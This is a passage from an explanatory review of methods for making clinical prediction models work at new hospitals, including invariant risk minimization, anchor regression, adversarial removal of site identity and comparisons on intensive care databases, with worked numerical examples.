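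That requirement is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the method minimises the average over hospitals of

R_e(w, Φ) + λ × ‖gradient of R_e with respect to w‖²

R_e is the prediction error at hospital e. The gradient shows how quickly that error would change if someone adjusted the predictor for that hospital alone. If the gradient is zero at every hospital, no hospital could reduce its error with a small local adjustment. The weight λ sets how strictly training enforces this zero-gradient condition.

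*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) restates the exact requirement in terms of outcomes. If a value of the representation occurs at two hospitals, patients with that value must have the same average outcome at both.

This requirement has a loophole when a record reveals which hospital it came from. In the earlier example, 30% of chest X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 2% at the other. A model could recognise the hospital from the markings on the image, ignore the lungs, and predict 30% or 2%. Its representation of the image would take a different value at each hospital, so it would meet the requirement, and neither hospital could improve the prediction by rescaling it. A representation that also used the lungs would have a lower error, so training would still favour it, but the requirement would not prevent it from using a separate rule for each hospital.

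#### Proofs of failure

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method fails. In their model, the target influences some underlying features the same way at every site and others differently from site to site. The recorded data mix both kinds. They assume unlimited patients from each site, so small samples cause none of the failures.

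When the mixture is linear and training is restricted to linear representations, the method finds the best stable predictor if there are more training sites than varying features. Otherwise, it relies on varying features. If a record had 30 features that depend on local practice, the method would therefore need data from more than 30 hospitals.

Training on too few hospitals can make an unstable representation look stable. Suppose two features depend on local practice. At the first hospital, sick patients score 3 units higher than healthy ones on one feature and 1 unit higher on the other. At the second hospital, the gaps are 1 and 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum is 4 units higher in sick patients at both hospitals, so a representation that adds them passes the stability test if the scores are equally spread out at both. At a third hospital, where the gaps are 1 and 0, the sum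 is only 1 unit higher and the model is badly wrong. If the third hospital had been in the training data, no weighted sum of the two features would have passed.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few sites, a predictor that uses only varying features can have a lower training error than the best stable predictor, in which case training would select the unstable one.

For non-linear mixtures, they show that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves like the best stable predictor at the training sites. At a sufficiently different site, however, it gives almost the same predictions as a model trained in the ordinary way. If the associations that vary between sites are reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The proof doesn't show that training would find this predictor, but it means that a low value of the objective guarantees little about performance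 at an unusual hospital. The same results apply to several related methods, including one that penalises differences in error between sites.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* finds a separate problem with the practical version of the method, which uses a linear predictor. Even on very simple problems like those that motivated it, this version can miss the stable relationship and do worse at new sites than ordinary training.

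### Anchor regression

Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization are both designed to find a relationship that is exactly the same everywhere. That can be too cautious, since a new hospital's practice is unlikely to be arbitrarily different. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) lets the developer choose how large a difference to guard against.

The method needs an "anchor", a variable that records where the differences come from, such as the hospital. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that minimise

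Σ_e [ Σ_i (y_i − x_i b)² + (γ − 1) × n_e × (mean residual at hospital e)² ]

The inner sum runs over the n_e patients at hospital e, and a residual is the actual value minus the predicted one. With γ = 1, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another.

#### An example with two hospitals

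One of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples has a structure that can model a treatment policy, although the medical labels here are invented. A model predicts how much weight a patient will gain in hospital (Y) from the amount of intravenous fluid given (X). Both depend on the severity of illness (H), which is unrecorded. All amounts are relative to the average, and H and every noise term have mean 0 and variance 1.

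X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

A is 1 at a hospital that gives a lot of fluid and −1 at one that gives little. Each unit of fluid adds one unit of weight, but the sickest patients receive more fluid and retain more of it.

Ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 5/3, or about 1.67. This is higher than the true effect of 1 because a large dose is also a sign of severe illness. At the generous hospital, the average patient receives 1 unit of fluid and gains 1 unit of weight, but the model predicts a gain of 1.67. Its predictions are therefore 0.67 too high on average at that hospital and 0.67 too low at the other.

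The anchor coefficient is (γ + 4) / (γ + 2). With γ = 5 it is 1.29, which reduces the average error at each hospital to 0.29. As γ grows, the coefficient approaches 1 and the average errors approach 0. The table shows the mean squared error at the training hospitals and at new hospitals whose policies give 2, 3 or 5 units more fluid than the average.

| Model | Training hospitals | 2 units more | 3 units more | 5 units more |
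|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (1.67) | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| True effect of fluid (1) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Predicting with the true effect gives the same error at every hospital, but that error is larger than the anchor model's until a hospital's policy is about 3.5 units from the average. This is because it doesn't use the dose as a sign of severity, which helps prediction wherever practice is not too unusual.

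Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models like this one, anchor regression minimises the worst error over shifts whose squared size is up to γ times that seen in training. With γ = 5, the model is protected against a fluid policy up to √5, or about 2.2, times as far from the average as the training hospitals' policies.

The method protects only against the kinds of difference present in the training data. If the training hospitals differ only in how much fluid they give, no value of γ protects the model against a hospital that orders different tests.

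In another of their examples, the sites differ in the unrecorded factor, which here would mean that one hospital has sicker patients. The true causal effect then predicts worse than ordinary regression for every size of shift, because a high dose still indicates severe illness at the new hospital and a model restricted to the causal effect can't use that information.

### Nine intensive care databases

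*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) applies anchor regression to data from 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. Its motivating example is vasopressors, drugs that should have the same effect of raising blood pressure everywhere. They are also associated with death because doctors give them to very ill patients, and this association can change with treatment policy.

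The study's models had 100 to 200 features, including drugs, ventilation and indicators of missing measurements. Including treatments makes the study more relevant to treatment policy than Singh and colleagues' mortality study, whose features included no treatments. The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, severe kidney injury within 48 hours, the blood lactate level in 4 hours, and the creatinine level in 24 hours. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail.

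Londschien and colleagues used six core databases. When they tested on one of these, they trained on the other five. They set aside three more databases as particularly different: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records (NWICU), a Chinese children's hospital (PICdb), and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infection (Zigong). For these three, they trained the models on all six core databases.

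#### Extending the method to trees

Anchor regression is linear, but many intensive care models use boosted trees. Boosting builds a model from hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. Londschien and colleagues added the anchor penalty to this error, so each new tree is also fitted to reduce the average residual in each database. For yes-or-no outcomes, they replaced the residual with a similar quantity derived from the likelihood.

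The proof about worst-case shifts doesn't apply to trees. Trees have a practical advantage at an unusual hospital, though, because their predictions level off outside the range of the training data, while a linear model's keep rising or falling.

#### How much it helped

The table shows how much the penalty reduced squared error for creatinine, on a logarithmic scale, compared with the same type of model without it.

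| Test database | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| eICU, many American hospitals | About 1% | Slight |
| MIMIC-III, Boston, 2001–2008 | About 1% | Slight |
| HiRID, Switzerland | About 1% | None reported |
| NWICU, Chicago area | About 1% | None reported |
| SICdb, Austria | None reported | 1–3% |
| Zigong, China, suspected infection | None reported | 1–3% |
| PICdb, China, children | About 3% | 1–3% |
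| AUMCdb, Netherlands | None reported | None reported |
| MIMIC-IV, Boston, 2008–2022 | None reported | None reported |

For kidney injury, the penalty improved the boosted model's area under the precision-recall curve by about 4% at the children's hospital and about 1% at some of the others. For lactate and circulatory failure, it helped in some databases, often the three unusual ones.

These percentages look small, so Londschien and colleagues also measured how many local patients a hospital would need to train its own model to match the imported one. The best penalty roughly doubled that number at MIMIC-III for boosted trees, and at eICU, SICdb and Zigong for linear models. A 1% improvement can have this effect because a local model's error falls slowly once it has a reasonable amount of data.

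The gains depend on choosing γ well, which is hard without data from the new hospital. The usual approach is to leave out one training database at a time and see which value works best. This typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. A hospital that followed this procedure would therefore miss some of the possible gain, particularly where the potential gain was largest.

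#### What the gains say about treatment policy

The largest gain was at the children's hospital, where the patients were very different. Their typical creatinine level was a third to a half lower than in the other databases. The databases also differed in software, admission rules and which measurements staff recorded. The improvement is evidence that penalising differences between sites can help, but it doesn't show that the method removed the influence of treatment policy.

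Two other results make the causal explanation less certain. The penalty still helped when the anchor was the patient's diagnosis codes, which staff usually assign at the end of a stay. This violates the theory's requirement that an anchor not be a consequence of anything else in the model. Londschien and colleagues take it as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that some of the benefit comes from restraining the model more generally. In the linear models, the best γ fell about tenfold when the researchers increased an ordinary penalty on large coefficients tenfold, which suggests that the two penalties partly have the same effect.

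Treatment policy also affects two of the targets. A patient with high lactate counts as having circulatory failure if their blood pressure is low or they are receiving treatment to raise it, and starting dialysis can count as severe kidney injury. As with sepsis labels that depend on antibiotic orders, changing the model can't remove this influence.

#### Three amounts of local data

Londschien and colleagues also measured how performance changed as data from the new hospital's patients became available. They compared using the external model unchanged, refitting it to local patients, and training only on local patients. To refit a boosted model, they kept the structure of its trees and moved the predicted values at the ends of the branches toward values estimated from local patients.

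With very few local patients, the unchanged external model was best because there was too little local data to improve it reliably. With more local patients, refitting was best. Once there were enough, a model trained on local patients alone did at least as well, so the external data added nothing.

For five of the six core databases, the external data were about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, depending on the database and task. At the children's hospital, the external data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine.

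### Hiding the hospital's identity

Another approach aims to remove information about the hospital from the representation. A second network, called an adversary, is trained to predict each patient's hospital from the representation, while the main network is trained to predict the outcome and make the adversary's predictions less accurate. This would close the loophole in invariant risk minimization, since a model can't apply a separate rule to each hospital if its representation doesn't distinguish between them.

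Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, combined an adversary with a penalty on differences between the hospitals' best predictors. They report an AUROC of 0.842 at a held-out hospital, versus 0.819 for ordinary training. A classifier's accuracy at guessing the hospital from the representation fell from 72% to 40%. But they don't name the four hospital systems that supplied the data. The figures deserve little weight because other researchers can't repeat the test.

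Zhang and Li also assume that local practice affects the record but not the outcome. This assumption is false for any treatment that works. In the pneumonia data, for example, intensive care probably lowered the death rate of patients with asthma.

#### When hiding the hospital deletes real signal

If one hospital has sicker patients, a patient's severity of illness helps predict which hospital they are in. In a made-up example, 10% of patients at hospital A and 40% at hospital B are severely ill, and at both hospitals 50% of severely ill patients die, compared with 5% of the rest. Severity is an ideal feature because its relationship with death is the same at both hospitals, and a model that uses it has an AUROC of 0.74 at A and 0.80 at B.

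Now suppose that severity is the only information in the record. A representation that contains any information about severity will have different distributions at A and B, so the adversary can use it to predict the hospital better than chance. Hiding the hospital completely requires discarding severity, which lowers the AUROC to 0.5 at both hospitals.

Researchers have tried to require different things to match between hospitals, and the choice matters a great deal here.

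| What must match between hospitals | Hospital A | Hospital B | Can the model keep severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of patients who are severely ill | 10% | 40% | No |
| The share of patients who died who were severely ill | 53% | 87% | No |
| The risk of death for severely ill patients | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Ordinary adversarial training enforces the first requirement, that the features not reveal the hospital. Zhang and Li write that their method aims at the second, that patients with the same outcome have similar features across hospitals, but their training objective hides the hospital without regard to outcome. The second requirement suits diagnosis from symptoms when a disease looks the same everywhere and only its frequency varies, but it doesn't suit this example, where severity is a cause of the outcome. Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization are based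 on the third, that the same features predict the same risk at every hospital.

Zhu and colleagues warn that disease information can be lost in the same way when disease frequency and patient mix differ. Their example is a study that enrols older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger healthy people. Brain volume and memory both decline with age, so both can bias a model in the same direction. Their method still uses age to interpret a scan but tries to remove the link between age and disease that enrolment created.

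In simulations where that link reversed, the correction raised the AUROC for identifying the disease state from 0.04 to 0.88 when the method was given the true underlying variables. When it had to use a learned representation of the simulated data, the AUROC was only 0.12. On real intensive care data, the full model predicted deaths better than matched ordinary training when moved between eICU and MIMIC-IV, by 0.036 in one direction and 0.035 in the other. The paper describes these results as exploratory, partly because some of the test patients had been looked at during development.

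#### Evidence from images

How much real signal an adversary would delete depends on which features identify the hospital. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) examined this for brain MRI scans by removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' outputs. In the networks' deep layers, the score for identifying the site kept 95% to 99.8% of its value. Most of the site signal therefore didn't come from recorded differences between patients, although unrecorded ones, such as movement in the scanner, could have contributed. Developers could run this check before deciding whether to hide the site.

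Removing the site signal may not improve predictions, even when the signal comes mostly from equipment. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained a network on public X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Stanford without using diagnoses. They did this with and without an adversary, then trained a pneumonia classifier on the NIH images. The adversary lowered the accuracy of guessing an image's source from 99% to 85%, where chance is 50%.

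On a third collection, the average AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.780 to 0.724 with the adversary, but the result with the adversary varied so much between three training runs (a standard deviation of 0.096) that the drop may be due to chance. On the Stanford test images, the average rose from 0.731 to 0.800, but only eight of those images showed pneumonia. The experiment shows that a large reduction in the site signal needn't clearly improve prediction, but it doesn't establish whether the adversary helped or harmed the model.

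*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025), a study of microscope slides, reports that an adversary made the hospital harder to identify in most models while preserving their accuracy on disease. Preserving accuracy is a weaker result than improving it at a new hospital.

*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) used a much simpler correction on slides of stomach tissue, subtracting each hospital's average from its slides' features. Accuracy at guessing the hospital from the features fell from 91% to 71%. Stronger corrections brought it below 60% but did not improve tissue classification. Like an adversary, subtracting the average can remove information about disease if one hospital sees more advanced cases, because its average partly reflects that disease.

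#### A limit on stable information

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, give a mathematical reason not to discard everything that varies between sites. They prove that if the unstable features contain some information about the target that the stable ones lack, then at any given site the best predictor that uses both has a lower error than the best one that uses only the stable features.

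Their own method, for outlining structures in three-dimensional scans, gives the model both the original image and a more stable representation of it. During training, the method randomly hides parts of this input so the model can't rely on the original image alone.

The proof is of limited use for moving a model to a new hospital, because the best predictor that uses both kinds of feature differs from site to site, and nobody can identify the best one for a new hospital without data from that hospital. For example, the model trained on aspirin and pain at hospital 1 was perfect there but badly wrong at hospital 2.

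## Do stable models predict better at new sites?

A developer without data from the new hospital has to choose between an ordinary model, which uses the unstable features in the way that worked at the training hospital, and a stable model, which doesn't use them. In tests on real data, ordinary models have mostly predicted at least as well as stable ones, but few of those tests involved a large change in medical practice.

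### Why one error stays constant and the other grows

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that in linear models with normally distributed noise, a stable predictor has the same mean squared error at every site. A made-up example shows why. A model estimates how ill a patient is (Y, with mean 0 and variance 1) from a laboratory result (Z) and the number of tests that doctors ordered (X):

Z = Y + noise

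X = λY + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. The laboratory result Z reflects illness in the same way everywhere, but the ordering policy λ, the number of extra tests doctors order for each unit of illness, varies by hospital. At the training hospital, where λ is 1, ordinary regression predicts (Z + X) / 3. The stable model ignores test orders, X, and predicts Z / 2.

The stable model's error is Y − Z / 2, which has a mean square of 0.5. The policy λ doesn't appear in it, so no change in ordering habits can affect it. The ordinary model's mean squared error is

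[(2 − λ)² + 2] / 9

and this grows with the square of λ's distance from 2.

| Ordering policy (λ) | Ordinary model | Stable model | Best possible at that hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (training hospital) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The ordinary model predicts better than the stable model where λ is between about 0.4 and 3.6. It does best at a hospital where λ is 2, because test orders there are a clearer sign of illness than at the training hospital. Where doctors order fewer tests for sicker patients (λ = −1), its error is 1.22, which is higher than the error of 1 from predicting average illness for everyone.

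The last column shows what the stable model loses in accuracy. Where test orders carry no information about illness (λ = 0), it matches the best possible model. As the link between illness and test orders gets stronger, the best possible error approaches zero, while the stable model's error stays at 0.5. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the gap between a model's error and the best possible error at a site the model's regret.

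The aspirin example also has a break-even point between graph surgery and the ordinary model from hospital 1. Among hospitals where the rates of aspirin use for smokers and non-smokers add up to 100% (80% and 20%, 70% and 30%, and so on), the ordinary model is closer to the true risks wherever more than about 65% of smokers get aspirin. Graph surgery does better only after a policy has moved about halfway from hospital 1's to one that ignores smoking.

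### Average error across many sites

If λ varies between hospitals in a bell curve centred on the training value of 1, with standard deviation σ, the ordinary model's average error is (3 + σ²) / 9. This is lower than the stable model's average error when σ is below about 1.2. When the two averages are equal, the ordinary model still predicts better at about two thirds of hospitals, but the gap between the models is larger, on average, at the hospitals where it predicts worse.

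Subbaswamy and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with a training value of 5 for the unstable link. They drew 1,000 sites from each bell curve in a series that ran from narrow to wide. The ordinary model had lower average regret than the stable model for the narrower two thirds of these curves (σ below 3.1), but its maximum error was higher for every curve.

They also tried a compromise that starts from the stable features and adds unstable ones back as long as this lowers the expected error over the assumed range of sites. Its maximum error was as high as the ordinary model's until σ reached 3.3, which isn't surprising, since the procedure selects features by average error alone.

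The trade-off also appeared in the bike rental data. Subbaswamy and colleagues trained random forests on one season and tested them on the other three. The ordinary model used all four weather measurements, and the stable one used only humidity and wind speed. In the training season, the median error was 37 for the ordinary model and 41 for the stable one. In the other seasons, the ordinary model's average error was 51, and its best and worst results differed by 105. The stable model's average was 58, and its results differed by at most 35. Its worst error therefore can't have been above 93, while the ordinary model's must have been at least 105.

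The test somewhat favored the stable model because the researchers identified the stable features using data from all four seasons, including the rental counts that the models would later have to predict. A developer moving a model to a new hospital wouldn't have the equivalent data from that hospital.

In their later experiment with real emergency patients and simulated policies for ordering lactate tests, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the stable models did better wherever sepsis multiplied the odds of a test by less than about 2.7. Ordinary practice could produce an odds ratio that low. For example, a hospital that ordered the test by protocol, whether or not anyone suspected sepsis, would have a ratio near 1.

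### Sixteen tasks without a win for causal features

A common argument for causal models is that causes work the same way everywhere, so a model that predicts an outcome from its causes should also predict well in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people ("domains") and tested them on another.

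They sorted each task's features using published research and, for the intensive care tasks, a medical practitioner's advice. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the target and the target is unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose effect is plausible but uncertain or runs in both directions, such as obesity and diet. Where possible, they also identified features that the target affects, such as heart disease in the diabetes task.

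For the main comparison, they trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for new domains. They chose the models' settings using only data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

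Using causal features also didn't reduce the accuracy lost when models were moved to new sites. Models with all features lost significantly less in seven tasks. Causal models lost less only when predicting hospital deaths, because they predicted that every patient would survive.

In all five tasks that had features caused by the target, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. This happened even though a model using only the features caused by the target was no better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks did extremely badly in the new one.

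Methods that search for stable relationships did no better. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and four related methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction selected features as causal in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task, to check whether their result depended on how they had sorted the features. No subset clearly beat the full set except when predicting whether students would answer questions correctly in an online tutoring program. The subsets that did better in that task all left out the skill that the question tested, which is plainly a cause of answering correctly.

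### What the medical tasks did and didn't test

Eight of the tasks concern health or health care. None of them moves a model from one hospital to another.

| Task | Training domain | New domain | Listed drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | One racial group | Other racial groups | 4.7 |
| High blood pressure | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 1.4 |
| Length of intensive care stay | Other insurance or self-pay | Medicare | 5.8 |
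| Death in hospital | Other insurance or self-pay | Medicare | 3.9 |
| Readmission | Other admission sources | Emergency room | 7.8 |
| Lead in children's blood | Higher-income families | Families near or below the poverty line | 4.8 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 6.4 |
| Use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance only | −4.0 (a gain) |

In the two Medicare tasks, the same Boston hospital treated both groups, so treatment policy probably differed much less than it would between hospitals. The main difference was probably that Medicare patients are older. The sepsis task more closely resembles a change in practice, because patients who have spent two days in intensive care have already had a lot of treatment.

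Nastl and Hardt's explanation of their results fits this objection. If a new domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best prediction rule for one domain is also the best for the other. Flexible models with all the features get close to that rule, and removing features only moves them further from it. A stable model is therefore unnecessary when only the patient mix changes.

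The causal sets were also very small. The two intensive care tasks had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed five as causal. For predicting death, these were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Doctors would not expect to predict death in intensive care from those five features, so the failure of models that use only them is weak evidence about stable models that use vital signs and laboratory results.

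The arguably causal set partly answers this objection, since it had 1,445 features in the same tasks and still didn't beat the full set. In other tasks it was too similar to the full set for the comparison to be informative. For example, it contained 39 of the 40 features for sepsis and 42 of the 46 for readmission.

A more basic problem is that a stable set of features is not the same as the set of an outcome's causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. The causes of the disease form a stable set if the disease arises in the same way in two populations. But a symptom that presents the same way in both populations can be added without making the set unstable, and it may greatly improve the predictions. In the aspirin example, graph surgery gets most of its accuracy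 from chest pain, which is an effect of lung cancer.

Causes can also be unstable predictors if an unrecorded factor influences both a cause and the outcome. The guarantee that Nastl and Hardt set out to test assumes that the record contains every direct cause, which is unlikely for most diseases.

Nastl and Hardt accept the mathematics but question how often real data meet its assumptions. They think supporters of causal methods bear the burden of providing real datasets on which the methods succeed, which seems right. Their study refutes the general advice to predict from causes alone. The objections above explain why stable models might do better in other settings, but they don't show that the models actually do better.

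Two suggested sources of evidence are the Pittsburgh pneumonia data and a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues. In that study, models trained on a Boston hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 got much worse when the hospital changed its software in 2008, but they held up well when analysts first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts. This is probably better evidence for making old and new records comparable than for causal modelling, since the grouping mainly combined different entries for the same measurement.

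### When a non-causal feature stands in for something unrecorded

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) give another explanation of Nastl and Hardt's result in *When Shift Happens*. They argue that domains often differ in unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the target. A feature that doesn't cause the target can still help predict it by providing information about these factors.

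In the lung cancer example, 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the disease, and smoking is missing from the record. Suppose that half of the patients at the training hospital smoke, and 80% at a new one. The overall risk rises from 11% to 16.4%, but a model with no features would keep predicting 11%. Suppose the model can also use a record of chronic bronchitis, which in this invented example doesn't cause cancer but affects 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The model gives patients with bronchitis a higher risk, and more patients at the new hospital have it, so the average prediction rises to 12.5%. This closes a little over a quarter of the gap, and a better sign of smoking would close more.

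Aspirin could serve the same purpose if both hospitals prescribed it the same way. A feature that is worth keeping when hospitals have different patients can therefore be worth removing when their treatment practices differ.

In one of their simulations, Reddy and colleagues varied the average level of the unrecorded factor between sites. Within each site, the target rose with the recorded feature, but a regression on the pooled data predicted that it would fall. Invariant risk minimization produced a similar error. Giving the model summary statistics of each site, such as the feature's local average, corrected the direction, and adding a feature that reflected the unrecorded factor improved the predictions further.

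This is another reason not to hide the hospital's identity from a model. But a model can use a new hospital's averages only if it can learn from the training hospitals how such averages relate to the outcome.

### Comparisons on intensive care data

Two studies compared ordinary training with methods designed to find stable relationships, using sites that differ in time or place.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive care records from one Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019. The models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the start of invasive ventilation. Their features included prescriptions, procedures and laboratory tests, so a change in practice could affect the models directly.

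The AUROC of a sepsis model trained only on the earliest three years fell by 0.090 by the last period. But invariant risk minimization, adversarial training and three other methods didn't reliably beat ordinary training on the same years. Some results were significantly better and others significantly worse, but the AUROC never differed by more than 0.05. When the researchers used validation data to choose how strongly to apply each method, they usually ended up with a setting so weak that it hardly affected training. Applying the methods more strongly didn't help.

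Guo and colleagues translated the sepsis results into 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert above a predicted risk of 10%.

| Model | Missed sepsis cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| Trained on 2008–2010, tested on 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| Ordinary, trained on 2008–2016, tested on 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial, same years plus later patients without outcomes | 3 | 28 |

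The adversarial method's whole benefit here was one false alarm fewer.

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used 334,812 stays from four sources: a Dutch database, a Swiss one, one from Boston and the eICU collection of American hospitals. They trained neural networks on three sources to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, then tested them on the fourth. Holding out each source in turn for each of the three outcomes gave 12 tests of each method.

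Of the five special methods, CORAL makes the average and spread of the network's internal features match across hospitals, and GroupDRO gives extra weight during training to whichever source has the highest error. VREx penalises differences in error between sources. Fishr and MLDG use other ways to favour relationships that several hospitals share. The table gives each method's average AUROC over the 12 tests and its lowest AUROC on any source for each target.

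| Training method | Average | Lowest, death | Lowest, kidney injury | Lowest, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.711 |
| GroupDRO | 0.79 | 0.801 | 0.686 | 0.714 |
| CORAL | 0.78 | 0.785 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| MLDG | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| VREx | 0.75 | 0.791 | 0.656 | 0.672 |
| Fishr | 0.67 | 0.679 | 0.636 | 0.562 |

No method consistently beat ordinary training. The largest gain was for kidney injury in the Swiss data, where VREx raised the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.754, but on the same task in eICU, VREx lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656. A developer without Swiss data couldn't have known to use VREx only there.

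GroupDRO's lowest result was slightly better than ordinary training's for all three targets, as expected of a method designed to improve results for the worst group, but most of the differences are too small to matter. CORAL shows a clearer trade-off for kidney injury, with a better result at the worst source but a lower average across all four sources.

Rockenschaub and colleagues acknowledge that three training sources may be too few for these methods to recognise stable relationships, which is consistent with the proofs about invariant risk minimization. They add that ordinary training also improves with more hospitals, so adding hospitals might not change which approach predicts better.

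Checking only whether a model's score drops at a new site can hide how much better a local model would do. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 there and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 on the same Boston patients. The eICU model's regret, the gap between the two Boston scores, was 0.055 even though its own score didn't drop.

### What newer studies add

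Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why stable models often lose on realistic tests. The training sites may not vary enough to show which features are stable, and the stable features may predict poorly at the hospital where the model will be used. In their nine-database study, Londschien and colleagues avoided some of this loss by penalising unstable features instead of removing them. The gains were small but tended to be larger at unusual hospitals.

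Kostin and colleagues also work out when causal knowledge helps a developer who has a few patients with known outcomes from the new hospital. Suppose the developer has a short list of models, each stable under a different assumption about what has changed. If the best model's squared error is lower than the others' by Δ, choosing it reliably takes a number of local patients roughly proportional to 1/Δ, and no method can do much better. Simple cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ², which is a hundred times as many when Δ is 0.01.

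In their linear models, larger changes in mechanisms produce larger differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large. When a shift is small, the candidates perform so similarly that data from a few local patients can't show which is best, but choosing the wrong one makes predictions only slightly worse.

Contrary to Nastl and Hardt's advice, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that uses only variables an algorithm identified as direct causes. The paper reports high accuracy on patients aged 76 or over after training on younger ones, and also tests the model on patients admitted after 2014. These splits have the same weakness as the Medicare ones, since neither compares two hospitals. The paper acknowledges that other variables may contain information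 that the causal ones miss, and it includes a second version of the model that uses all the variables.

Simpler models may predict somewhat better at new sites, even without a causal method. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared models at a European university hospital and in the Boston records. Logistic regression and additive models transferred between the two more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often fitted local patterns too closely. But simpler networks failed just as badly as complex ones on the COVID-19 X-rays. A simple model is less likely to pick up many weak local patterns, but it can still learn a strong one.

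### Which differences favour which model

The evidence and the worked examples point to different choices for different kinds of shift.

| What differs at the new hospital | Likely better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of recorded kinds of patient | Ordinary model | The best prediction for each patient stays the same |
| An unrecorded trait of the patients, such as smoking | Ordinary model with many features | Some features reveal the trait |
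| Treatment policy, slightly | Ordinary model | The lost information costs more than the shift |
| Treatment policy, greatly or in reverse | Stable model | The ordinary model's error keeps growing |
| A mechanism that the developer assumed was stable | Neither reliably | The stable model depends on it too |

The fourth row has the least evidence from real hospitals. In the sepsis test of counterfactual normalization, for example, the researchers created the change in treatment. A fair test would need several hospitals that treat similar patients very differently, and models that include those treatments as features.

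Each additional mechanism that a model is protected against also reduces its performance. Subbaswamy and Saria's mortality model did worse when protected against 12 changes than when protected against two. A developer should therefore remove only the links that clinicians expect to change a lot.

### Average or worst-case error in medicine

Researchers who prefer stable models usually judge them by their worst-case performance. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this may be more sensible where safety is critical. In 2022 they were more cautious, noting that worst-case targets can be too conservative, but also that average performance is hard to define when nobody knows how common each kind of hospital is.

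The average error alone is a poor guide because it can hide serious harm. In the test-ordering example, suppose λ is 1 at 90 of 100 equally large hospitals and −1 at the other ten. The ordinary model's average error is 0.42, lower than the stable model's 0.50. But a tenth of the patients get predictions worse than having no model, and the ordinary model would still have the lower average error until 19 hospitals had the reversed policy.

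Guarding against the worst imaginable testing policy can harm patients at ordinary hospitals. At the 90 ordinary hospitals, the stable model's error is about 50% higher than the ordinary model's (0.50 against 0.33), and some of the extra errors could be missed diagnoses. If no real hospital orders fewer tests for sicker patients, the stable model makes these extra errors to protect against something that never happens.

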